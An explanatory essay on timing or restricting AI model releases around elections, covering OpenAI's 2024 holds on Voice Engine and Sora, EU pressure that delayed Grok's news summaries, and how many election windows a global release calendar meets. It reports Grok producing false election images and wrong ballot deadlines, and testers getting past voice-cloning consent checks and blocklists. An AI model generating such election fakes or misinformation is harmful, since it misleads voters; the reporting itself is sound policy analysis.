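# Should AI model releases be timed or restricted around elections?

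## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

AI companies release new models throughout the year, and an election is nearly always close somewhere. Some of these models can copy a person's voice, produce realistic photos or videos, or talk with voters about the candidates. When such a model is ready a few weeks before a vote, the company can release it on schedule, wait until after the count, or release it with some abilities disabled. A government can leave that choice to the company or make it itself.

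Most of the worry is about *synthetic media*, meaning images, audio or video made or altered with AI, whether or not they are meant to deceive. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. An AI-drawn sunrise on a party's poster is synthetic media but not a deepfake. A *cheapfake* is misleading media made without AI, such as a speech cut to reverse its meaning or old riot footage presented as new. Rules about AI models do nothing to prevent cheapfakes. People also worry that chat models will give voters wrong information or persuade them to change their vote.

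### From a delay to a label

If a company has a voice-cloning model ready five weeks before a national election, its bluntest option is a *release hold*, a delay in making a model or feature available. The company may choose the hold itself, or a regulator may urge it. During 2024, OpenAI held back its voice cloner, Voice Engine, and its video generator, Sora. Holds for reasons other than elections have since become common. TIME's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) describes leading companies restricting access to their most capable models over fears about cybersecurity and biological research.

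Under *pre-release approval*, the company may not offer the model until an authority permits it. How restrictive this is depends on how quick and how strict the authority is. The United States now has some of what such a system would need. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in 2026 that a task force would assess new models before deployment, and leading companies agreed to submit them. However, the task force focuses on national security, and testing a model is a much weaker power than forbidding its release.

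The company could also choose a narrower restriction, either launching everywhere except in the country about to vote or launching everywhere without the ability to clone real people's voices. The regional restriction would not stop voters from hearing cloned voices, because audio made abroad reaches them as easily as audio made at home.

A *guardrail* is narrower still. It is a limit built into a released system, such as a refusal to depict candidates. A content ban is a law or platform rule that forbids certain material, such as deepfakes of candidates. It puts the duty on the speaker instead of the toolmaker, and the choice of tool may not matter. A label leaves the material up and tells viewers where it came from. Labels often depend on *provenance data*, a watermark or attached record showing that AI made the file. Harper (2024) warned that a screenshot can strip out the attached record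 and that many models add no watermark. The warning appears in *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers*, a set of proposals from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties nonprofit.

Any of these measures can apply all year or only during an *election window*, a fixed number of days before a vote and sometimes after it. A similar but older rule is the *silence period*, a legal ban in some countries on campaigning or election coverage just before and during the vote. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, explains in its *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* that the period usually lasts a day and gives voters time to digest what they have heard. Most Council of Europe states have one. During Cyprus's silence period in May 2026, political advertising had to stop on social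 media and apps, among other places, according to Cyprus Mail's *Election campaigning ends ahead of Sunday's parliamentary vote* (2026).

Harper counted more than 80 countries with elections in 2024. If each had a 30-day window restricting AI releases, an average of six or seven countries would have been inside one on any given day that year. A company that held every release for every election would hardly release anything, so in practice someone has to decide which elections justify holding a release.

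### Why the date might matter

The usual case for special rules begins with a fake released shortly before a vote. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who in 2023 ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, described an example in a Fortune opinion piece that September. In his scenario, a deepfake video of a presidential candidate using a racial insult goes viral three days before the election, and even the best detectors fail to catch it. The candidate's staff deny that it is real, but nobody believes them, and swing states shift to the opponent, who wins.

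A silence period could make this worse. In Cyprus the ban covers political statements and news items about the election, except those the returning officer issues or authorises. If a faked confession by a candidate appears on the Saturday, the candidate may need an official's permission to answer it.

But this argument is about when a fake is published, and a release hold changes when a new tool becomes available. Someone who wants to publish a forged recording on the last Friday of a campaign can make it with software that came out two years earlier. The argument supports a hold only if *new* tools can be shown to be especially dangerous.

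There is some evidence that detectors miss more fakes when the fakes come from newer tools. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, trained a detector on one collection of real and fake webcam videos and then tested it on fakes from tools about six months newer. It caught 98.7% of fakes of the kind it had trained on, but only 64.2% of the newer ones. The old detector lacked examples of the newer fakes, and one trained on the newer collection caught over 99% of them.

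Detector makers need output from the new model, so they learn nothing if the company simply keeps it on its own servers for five weeks. The period when detectors work poorly on that output still begins on the day of release, whenever that is. A hold does move this period past the current election, which may be all that anyone wants, but it doesn't prepare anyone for the next election unless the company shares samples during the hold.

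Existing detectors are also less accurate outside the laboratory than in laboratory tests. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, in which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. Chatbots are not a reliable check for voters either. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular ones in 2026, and *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. If detection already fails on fakes from older generators, releasing a new one does less to weaken it.

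The public also has to adapt, and delay has a more natural role here. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend staged release, in which a company widens access step by step. This gives society time to put defences in place, such as public awareness campaigns and better ways to verify genuine footage. They also describe the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a true recording as fake. A much-publicised voice cloner could plausibly increase that advantage before anyone misuses it, because a candidate caught on tape could cite the launch as a reason to doubt the recording.

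These risks are more serious than ordinary product risks because a country cannot easily hold an election again. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's 2024 presidential election, citing undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), which followed that decision, starts from the principle that voters must be able to trust that their vote is final. It would allow annulment only in very exceptional circumstances, when irregularities raise genuine doubts about the result.

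That test is hard to apply to fakes. If officials count some ballots twice, a court can compare the number of those ballots with the winning margin, but nobody can count the votes that a forged recording changed. The Commission acknowledges that campaign violations are hard to quantify in this way. It also found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's own campaign messages could justify annulment under current European case law. An election result changed by a late fake would therefore probably stand, which is a real reason to try to prevent such fakes rather than rely on a remedy afterwards, though it doesn't settle which kind of prevention to use.

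Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that election officials now fear fake evidence of fraud on election night more than fake candidate ads. If so, the danger continues after the polls close, and a restriction that ends on election day ends too early.

### What a release adds

*Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess it, adapted from computer security. The analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, then asks how much of that harm occurs without the new model and which defences already deal with it. The analyst looks for evidence of what the model adds only after answering these questions. The last steps are to consider how easily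 defenders could respond and to state the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven existing studies of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete.

The marginal risk of a voice model can differ from one victim to the next. Suppose free tools can already clone a voice from ten minutes of clean recording, and the new model needs fifteen seconds. That adds almost no risk for a presidential candidate, because hours of speeches are online, but it adds a great deal for a county election official whose only public recording is a short clip from a meeting. Harper also worried about cloned voices of election officials telling staff to mishandle ballots. People who consider only famous candidates can overestimate or underestimate the marginal risk.

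The comparison also depends heavily on *open-weight models*, whose files anyone can download and run. As Kapoor and colleagues explain, the developer can stop further downloads from the official page but cannot withdraw the copies people already have. It also cannot see how people use those copies, and users can retrain a model to remove its guardrails. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

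A company that holds back its voice cloner prevents very little if people already have an open-weight cloner of similar quality on their laptops. The argument for waiting is strongest when the model awaiting release is itself open-weight, because its publisher can't disable the copies people download. A company that finds people using its closed model to forge a candidate's voice ten days before a vote can disable the feature that afternoon. But a rule about waiting is also harder to apply to open-weight models, because many different developers publish them and some are outside the voting country's reach.

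### The main positions

Based on his scenario, Suleyman called for an explicit and prompt ban on AI and chatbots in electioneering, starting with the 2024 US race. The ban would have applied to the use of models in campaigning, not to their release, so companies could have gone on releasing them throughout the campaign. It would have restrained parties and consultants who care about election law, but presumably not whoever made the video in his example.

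Harper took nearly the opposite position on timing, arguing that developers should enforce their election policies at all times, not only around election day. Deceptive material also appears in years without a major national vote, and filters depend on up-to-date lists of candidates and false stories, which a company cannot produce overnight. CDT's 22 recommendations to AI developers include prohibiting realistic deceptive depictions of political figures and events, barring campaign uses at least in the short term, and pointing users to official voting information.

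Harper did leave room for some "break-the-glass" steps close to a vote, such as labels aimed at a rumour that has just emerged, and for extra staff during active election periods. The recommendation closest to a release hold is that developers should not release tools that clone the natural voices of real people, and it has no end date. CDT therefore considered these tools too dangerous to release at any time, not only before an election. That position is hard to answer if the case for a hold rests on the harm a tool can do and not on its novelty.

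Powers Gardner and Cleland would punish narrow kinds of deception rather than regulate the technology. Their practical objection is that AI is hard to define in a statute. Under a narrow definition, a liar can switch to another tool, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing and even autocomplete.

Others think the fear is out of proportion. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued this early in the AI boom in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), and Simon and Altay argued it again after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). Their main reason is that mass persuasion rarely works, with or without AI. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections was zero. They argue that votes depend mostly on partisanship and identity, that people resist messages from sources they distrust, and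 that any message has to compete for attention. Simon and Altay add that attention to AI may distract from older threats such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials.

This is a strong argument against expecting AI to swing national elections in democracies, which is the paper's subject. It applies less to a false message about where to vote or forged footage of a ballot count, because either can work without changing anyone's political opinions.

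### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a delayed video generator, a chatbot that declines to discuss candidates, and a criminal statute:

1. What harm did people expect?
2. Could the measure have prevented it, given the other tools available at the time?
3. What did the measure cost?
4. Could anyone enforce it?

Harms are easier to assess when we specify who does what to whom. "Misinformation" is too vague to test, but we can check after an election whether someone released a forged recording of a candidate in the final weekend, or whether a chatbot gave the wrong registration deadline.

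The second question applies the marginal-risk test to a measure instead of a model. Someone can believe that deepfakes do serious damage and still think a particular hold is pointless, because forgers have several other tools.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or count what people lose when a model stays unreleased, so those losses need separate treatment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election, and that in a February 2026 poll 39% of US voters said they were likely to use them to learn about candidates or elections. A release hold only delays these people's access to a better model by a few weeks. A guardrail that refuses every election question sounds milder but can deprive voters of more, because it takes away the answers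 altogether. The losses can also fall unevenly between candidates. Harper wanted campaign uses barred for the time being, but accepted that cheap AI tools could help a challenger compete with a well-funded incumbent.

A company can easily hold back its own closed model, and outsiders can easily check that it has, but the hold does not bind competitors. Rules on what people may publish need someone to watch for breaches. In France, for example, the regulator has to spend resources policing the news blackout that the law imposes before a vote, according to the ACE Project, an online reference on running elections. Any rule that depends on how dangerous a model is also needs someone to measure the danger before release, and for persuasion that has become less likely. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI said in April 2025 it would no longer check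 before release how well a model can persuade or manipulate people, an ability that might help someone sway an election.

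## OpenAI's delay of Voice Engine and Sora in 2024

OpenAI mentioned elections when explaining why it was holding back its video generator, Sora, and its voice cloner, Voice Engine. Neither was available to the general public when Americans voted on 5 November 2024. OpenAI released Sora about a month later. Two years later, it still limits voice cloning to approved customers.

### From the first demonstrations to release

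OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024. It could turn a still image or a brief description into up to a minute of realistic video, according to Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*. At first only safety testers and some artists, filmmakers and designers had access. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, argued in Gulf News' *Sora* that OpenAI should seriously consider waiting until after the US election to release it. OpenAI had tested its language model GPT-4 for about six months before release, and she calculated that on the same schedule Sora would become public in August, three months before the election.

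In March 2024, the Wall Street Journal asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether she was comfortable releasing Sora before November. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* that she called misinformation "certainly a consideration" and said OpenAI would not release anything it wasn't confident about when it came to "global elections". She also said Sora was still much more expensive to run than DALL-E, the company's image generator.

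OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022, before Sora. By the end of 2023, the model supplied the spoken voices in ChatGPT and six preset voices that developers could use to have text read aloud. OpenAI held back only one feature, the ability to create a new voice from a recording of any person. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn't be allowed to use anyway* (2025), drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, says that OpenAI had planned to offer this feature to developers on 7 March 2024 and had already set prices.

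OpenAI postponed the launch of Voice Engine and instead published a preview, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), on 29 March. In it, the company described cloning a voice from 15 seconds of audio and said this carried serious risks that were "especially top of mind in an election year". About ten developers had access by then. OpenAI had planned to admit up to 100 but cut the number after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists, a spokesperson told The Japan Times (2024).

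OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December 2024, 34 days after the US election. According to the launch post, *Sora is here* (2024), it was available wherever ChatGPT was, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI had withdrawn Sora by 26 April 2026.

Voice cloning never had an equivalent launch. In December 2025 OpenAI announced "broader access" to what it now calls Custom Voices, but only for eligible customers (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). OpenAI's developer documentation from autumn 2026 still included that restriction. Customers have to apply through the sales team, and the speaker has to record a set sentence giving consent.

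### How much elections had to do with it

Murati's answer is the best evidence that elections mattered in Sora's delay. Bloomberg had also reported in February that OpenAI didn't want to take safety risks with so many elections that year. But Bloomberg's second reason, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack*, was that the model wasn't ready. In one clip OpenAI made for Bloomberg, a parrot turned into a monkey. Tim Brooks, a research director on the project, said at about the same time that the team had no timeline for making Sora a product, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora will not be released "anytime soon"*.

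On 31 October, five days before the US vote, OpenAI's product chief Kevin Weil explained Sora's delay in a Reddit Q&A. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*, he said the company needed to perfect the model, get safety and impersonation right, and find enough computing capacity. He didn't mention elections, nor did OpenAI in its December launch post. The version it launched was new and much faster than the model it had shown in February. The cost of running the earlier model might therefore have been enough to keep Sora off the market for much of the year.

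OpenAI never said that it was waiting until after the US election. People infer this from the date of Sora's December release, which fits either a delay for the election or an engineering schedule. Murati's remarks make it reasonable to infer that the election was one of several reasons for Sora's delay.

The evidence that elections drove the delay is much weaker for Voice Engine than for Sora. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Release Of Voice Cloning Tool, Amid Election Concerns* (2024) presented the delay as an effort to reduce misinformation before important elections, which goes further than OpenAI did. OpenAI mentioned the election year in half a sentence of its post, and the first step it recommended was for banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as a password, which addresses a fraud risk that exists year-round. BGR speculated that OpenAI may have wanted to avoid controversy in an election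 year. If elections had been the main reason, OpenAI could have released the feature in the winter of 2024, but the restriction has outlasted both that year's presidential election and the 2026 midterms.

OpenAI was holding back particular abilities that it considered easy to misuse, but it had no general rule against releasing products near an election. In the same week as Weil's remarks, it added web search to ChatGPT, which gave millions of Americans a new way to look up candidates days before they voted.

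### What forgers could already use

Other companies offered voice cloning to the public while OpenAI withheld Voice Engine in 2024. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024), an Associated Press story from the day of the preview, noted that a number of startups already sold the technology. Two months later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), a test of six of the most popular public cloning tools. Its researchers tried to make each tool produce five false statements in the voices of eight politicians. In one, a clone of Donald Trump's voice told people not to vote because of a bomb threat. Of the 240 attempts, 193 produced a convincing clone.

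The 80% success rate may be somewhat high, because the group campaigns for stricter rules and its own researchers decided what counted as convincing. Even if the true rate is lower, a forger needs only one tool that works, and two of the six (Speechify and PlayHT) succeeded on every attempt. Global News reported that all six let users make a short clip for free.

Forgers could also avoid commercial services. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025) lists more than a dozen voice-cloning and voice-conversion programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The oldest dates from 2019, and most came out before the Voice Engine preview.

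Voice Engine was distinctive for how little audio it needed, which could matter for cloning the voice of a local election official with few public recordings. But at least one competing product also needed little audio. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) describes using a product from the company ElevenLabs to clone 220 speakers from only each person's first two recorded responses.

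No known fake from 2024 needed Voice Engine or Sora, but that was almost guaranteed, because hardly anyone outside a small group of testers had access to them. The New Hampshire robocall in President Biden's cloned voice went out in January, before OpenAI had publicly shown either product. PolitiFact found that many of the misleading clips and images that went viral during the US campaign were cheapfakes. Forgers managed without OpenAI's products, but nobody can count the extra fakes that people would have made with them.

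For voices, that number is probably small, because the substitutes were good and cheap. For video, it is less clear. While OpenAI waited, several Chinese companies released video generators, including Kling and MiniMax, and the US company Runway released two new models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is stuck in research limbo*, Runway's models didn't yet match what OpenAI had demonstrated. Olson had imagined someone faking footage of enormous queues in bad weather to convince voters that it wasn't worth going out. Someone trying this in the summer of 2024 might have made a better video with Sora than with anything on sale, although real footage of a queue from another year would have worked too.

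Olson also made an argument about reach. Of the arguments for the delay, it is the hardest to dismiss on the evidence.

More than 100 million people used ChatGPT each week, and she expected OpenAI to build Sora into it. Many of them would never have looked for a specialist video tool, so a launch could have produced many more fakes even if it made no new kind of fake possible. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* quotes a similar, later point from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. He thinks people were too quick to dismiss fears about AI and elections, because OpenAI released its much better image generator only after the 2024 vote and people promptly used it for propaganda.

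### What the delay bought

Delaying a release gives a company time to build safeguards. By December, OpenAI had added provenance data and visible watermarks to Sora's videos and built an internal search tool to help check whether a clip came from Sora. It had also brought in outside testers, including disinformation specialists, and it let only a small pilot group upload images of people. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* lists misleading videos and misuse of a person's likeness among the risks this work addressed. A March launch would have had fewer of these protections, regardless of when elections were held.

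For Voice Engine, OpenAI said that any wide release of voice-cloning technology should include a check that the speaker has consented and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people. ElevenLabs was already selling its product with such a list. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests, the list blocked clones of Biden, Trump, Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, but not of politicians from the European Union. A company can therefore protect candidates without delaying a release, if it keeps the list complete. Consent checks seem less reliable. Three of the other tools required users to supply a specific spoken statement, and the researchers got past that requirement in most of their tests.

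Delaying a release also gives everyone else time to prepare. Besides asking banks to phase out voice authentication, OpenAI called for public education, policies to protect people's voices, and better ways to trace the origin of recordings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company had been demonstrating the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023. An official who has heard a clone made from 15 seconds of speech will probably be more careful about instructions given by phone.

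But the official learns that from the demonstration, and would learn it just as well if the product went on sale the next month. The delay helps only if people use the extra time, and OpenAI set no deadlines in its post for banks or anyone else. Banks also needed to act because other voice cloners were already on sale, so this preparation was overdue by the time OpenAI asked for it. The case for giving people time is better for video, because Sora was ahead of the video tools the public could use.

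Delaying a release also does not address the liar's dividend, because once people know the technology exists, a politician can dismiss real footage as AI-generated without having access to a tool like Sora. PolitiFact recorded that Trump falsely claimed during the 2024 campaign that a video montage of his gaffes was AI-generated, and that he said the same of a crowd of Harris supporters.

### What the delay cost

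The Voice Engine preview describes benefits that people lose when a company withholds voice cloning. OpenAI's partners included an education company that produced reading help for children and a firm that translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Dimagi, which makes software for community health workers, used the model to coach them in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox gave people who cannot speak a voice that didn't sound robotic. Doctors at a Rhode Island hospital group restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project.

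These partners kept their access, so the delay hurt similar organisations that never got it. The roughly 90 developers OpenAI cut from its plan are the clearest example. BGR reports that the company had wanted developers whose projects had a social benefit or used the technology in innovative and responsible ways. Some could presumably buy a similar service from ElevenLabs or another firm. That reduces the harm from the delay, but also its benefit, since a forger could find a substitute as easily as a speech therapist could.

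OpenAI also gave up revenue, though nobody outside the company can say how much. It had planned to charge $15 per million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) for standard voices and $30 for high-quality ones, and it had applied to trademark the Voice Engine name ten days before the preview. The effect of Sora's delay on revenue is harder to judge, because each video was so expensive to make in early 2024 that an early launch might have lost money, and because OpenAI later included Sora in existing subscriptions at no extra charge.

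Competitors, some of them less careful, could sign up the customers OpenAI turned away. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse* found that four of six voice-cloning companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. As of 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI lets developers create up to 30 custom voices for free, while OpenAI's customers still need approval to clone a voice from a recording.

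The main weakness of a voluntary hold is that the most cautious company loses users to companies that didn't wait. A rule about use avoids this problem because it applies no matter which tool someone uses. The US Federal Communications Commission adopted one in February 2024 when it made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* noted.

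### Fitting releases around the world's elections

Murati spoke of "global elections", and some arithmetic shows how many release dates a company would have left if it tried to avoid all of them. Suppose that *N* national elections fall at random during a year, and that the company releases nothing in the *w* days before each one. The chance that a single election window misses any given day is 1 − *w*/365. The chance that all *N* windows miss it is that number raised to the power *N*. The share of the year that falls inside at least one window is therefore:

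1 − (1 − *w*/365)^*N*

With 50 elections, 30-day windows cover about 99% of the year, leaving roughly five days for releases. Windows of 14 days cover 86%, and two-day windows, about the length of a silence period plus polling day, cover 24%.

The formula fits the 2024 calendar well, even though election dates aren't random. Many countries vote on Sundays, and few vote in August. The last column below uses 70 national and European votes from that year, counting only first rounds and dating each vote by its final day of polling.

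| Window before each vote | Formula, 50 elections | Formula, 70 elections | Actual dates in 2024, 70 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 14 days | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 days | 24% | 32% | 30% |

With 30-day windows, the only free days in 2024 were 30 and 31 December, and elections in January 2025 would have ruled those out too. With 14-day windows, 22 days were free, and the longest run, from 8 to 15 December, happened to include Sora's launch on 9 December. A 30-day rule would have forbidden that date because Croatia held a presidential election on 29 December. Croatians couldn't use Sora anyway, but The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator for ChatGPT subscribers* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the European delay to regulation.

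The burden of a pre-election hold depends mostly on whose elections the company counts. Holding releases for 30 days before each US presidential and midterm election would take up about 4% of the time. If the company counts five elections a year, wherever they are, 30-day windows cover 35% of the year, and with ten elections they cover 58%.

American companies seem to give priority to American elections. OpenAI originally planned to launch voice cloning on 7 March 2024, three days before Portugal's parliamentary election. It launched GPT-4o on 13 May, while parts of India were voting. ElevenLabs protected the voices of leading American and British politicians but not those of Emmanuel Macron or Ursula von der Leyen. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that gap only weeks before the European Parliament election. A company has obvious reasons to worry most about voters, journalists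 and legislators in its own country, but a product held until after an American election may be released just before an election elsewhere.

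## Government control of releases: Grok in the EU and India's 2024 advisory

In May 2024, the American social network X, owned by Elon Musk, delayed a feature of its Grok chatbot by about three and a half weeks because of a European election, but only after a regulator raised concerns. Two months earlier, the Indian government had gone further by telling companies to get its permission before offering some AI models. That instruction lasted two weeks, and there is no known case of the government refusing a model under it.

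### The feature X held back

On 15 May 2024, X began offering Grok's search assistant to paying subscribers in the EU. X's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today (2024), said all users would get "contextualised trends", which were Grok's news summaries of topics people were discussing on the site, once the European Parliament elections were over. Clark's *X to pause part of AI tool Grok until after EU elections* (2024) reports that an EU official said on 16 May that X was pausing the summaries after the European Commission, the EU's executive, had raised concerns. Voting ended on 9 June, 25 days after X's announcement.

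Only subscribers could use the assistant, and they had to open it and ask it something. Social Media Today estimated that fewer than 0.5% of X's users paid for a subscription. The summaries were meant for everyone, including people who would never ask a chatbot about politics. If Grok presented a joke about a candidate as news in the last week of the campaign, the assistant might repeat the mistake to a few subscribers, while a summary could show it to millions. If the main worry was how fast a false story could spread, X held back the riskier feature.

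Grok had already spread several false stories, and Social Media Today found it puzzling that regulators would mind less in July than in May if they thought it might spread more. One reasonable answer is that people can correct a false story in July long before they next vote. But X didn't promise to make the summaries more accurate in the meantime. Unless it did so anyway, Europeans would get the same error-prone feature a few weeks later, and some of them would soon be voting in national elections.

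The delay did very little harm. European users went without summaries of posts they could read for themselves, and X lost a few weeks of usage on a free feature.

### How EU law produced the delay

The Commission cannot approve or reject a new feature before launch. Its influence over X came from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The act places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess their "systemic risks", including harm to public debate and elections, at least once a year and before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

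Once a platform has identified a risk, Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. These can include a delay, a warning label or a better filter, and the platform makes the initial choice. It must send its report to the Commission as soon as the report is complete, but the public gets to see it much later. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* explains that the first group of platforms had until 25 November 2024 to publish their first reports. That was more than five months after the European elections.

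*Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 April, about six weeks before the vote. It recommended that platforms test generative AI systems with elections specifically in mind, using their own staff and outside experts, before releasing them to the public. It also recommended a "staggered release approach", so that companies could catch unintended effects while few people were using a system. X's launch, to subscribers first and everyone else later, looks a lot like this.

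The European Commission also recommended an election window for protective measures in general, starting one to six months before the electoral period and ending at least a month after the vote. X planned to resume its launch as soon as the elections ended, before that window would have closed. However, a platform can ignore a recommendation and still comply with the DSA if it deals with the risk adequately in some other way.

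X had good reason to cooperate. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against it in December 2023, and fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. On 8 May 2024, a week before the Grok launch, the Commission demanded details of X's assessment of how generative AI might affect elections. The announcement, *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024), also says that X had cut its team of content moderators by almost 20% since October 2023 and reduced the number of EU languages they covered from eleven to seven. X had until 17 May to answer the questions about AI, and it announced the delay to its summaries two days before that deadline.

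Microsoft was under similar pressure at the same time but didn't delay anything, since its AI features were already running in Bing. The Commission had asked about their risks in March and thought the answer was incomplete. In *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024), it gave the company until 27 May to hand over internal documents or face possible fines of up to 1% of annual turnover. The suspected risks included chatbot errors and deepfakes that could mislead voters. Europeans could keep using the features in the meantime. A regulator that relies on timing has much more influence over a product that hasn't launched than over one already in wide use, even when both carry the same risk.

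### Grok during the American campaign

The United States had no law like the DSA when X added an image generator to Grok on 13 August 2024, twelve weeks before the presidential election. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested it within days. In *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, Brewster and Rubinson (2024) report that NewsGuard asked three image generators to illustrate 20 false stories from its database. Grok produced a usable image for 16 of them, Midjourney for 9, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for 2.

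The gap was widest on the American campaign. Five prompts involved Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Kamala Harris, including Biden in hospice care and a fake birth certificate showing that Harris was born abroad. Grok accepted all five, and both of its competitors refused them all. Midjourney had announced in March that it would block images of Biden and Trump, and DALL-E 3 rejected requests that named public figures. Grok did decline to show Volodymyr Zelensky wearing a Nazi symbol or Xi Jinping having a stroke.

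NewsGuard used only twenty prompts, and it measured whether the tools would produce the pictures, not whether anyone would believe them. Still, a difference of 16 to 2 is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. It also shows that guardrails could achieve most of what people might have wanted from a delay, since OpenAI's image generator was available throughout the campaign and refused nearly everything NewsGuard asked for.

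Holding back Grok's image generator until after the election would probably have helped only against casual users. The generator ran on FLUX.1, a model from the German start-up Black Forest Labs, which had published open-weight versions on 1 August. X added convenience, because a subscriber could make a fake and post it to a huge audience without leaving the site.

Grok's best-known election error that summer was about ballot deadlines. Within hours of Biden's withdrawal in July, it gave users false information that the deadline for putting presidential candidates on the ballot had passed in nine states. All nine still had plenty of time to add Harris. Gurley (2024), writing in The American Prospect, reports that X took a week to deal with the problem. Five secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states, then wrote to Musk and asked him to have Grok send voters to CanIVote.org,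 a nonpartisan information site. An election specialist at the Brennan Center told Gurley that several other prominent chatbots already sent people to official sites, and that X had begun making improvements after the letter.

Only subscribers could use Grok at the time, so few voters saw the mistake directly, although those who did could share it. But it came from the kind of assistant that X had been free to launch in Europe three weeks before an election. A check before release would probably not have caught it either. Grok had been available to Americans since November 2023, and a tester that autumn was unlikely to ask about ballot deadlines after a presumptive nominee's sudden withdrawal. A quick way to report errors and a duty to correct them would have been far more useful than a later launch date.

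### The investigation that came in 2026

On 26 January 2026, 20 months after Grok's European launch, the Commission formally began investigating whether X had assessed Grok's risks before deployment. Germany, Poland and Romania had held national elections in the meantime, but the immediate reason for the investigation was that X users had been getting Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said it would examine whether X had sent it a special risk report before deploying Grok functions with a critical impact. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists the provisions that X may have breached, including the Article 34 duty that already applied in May 2024.

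There is some evidence that X didn't take that duty very seriously. Suzanne Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the DSA and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), she argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X could still have sent the Commission a separate report on Grok, and whether it did is part of the investigation. Other platforms' reports are thin too. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD of the reports that platforms published in November 2025, found little progress on elections since the first round.

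By 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared, the Commission still had not decided whether X had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA). Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, notes that the Commission can impose measures during the investigation if X doesn't change the service enough, or accept commitments from X instead. Meanwhile, the EU has passed a separate ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect that same week.

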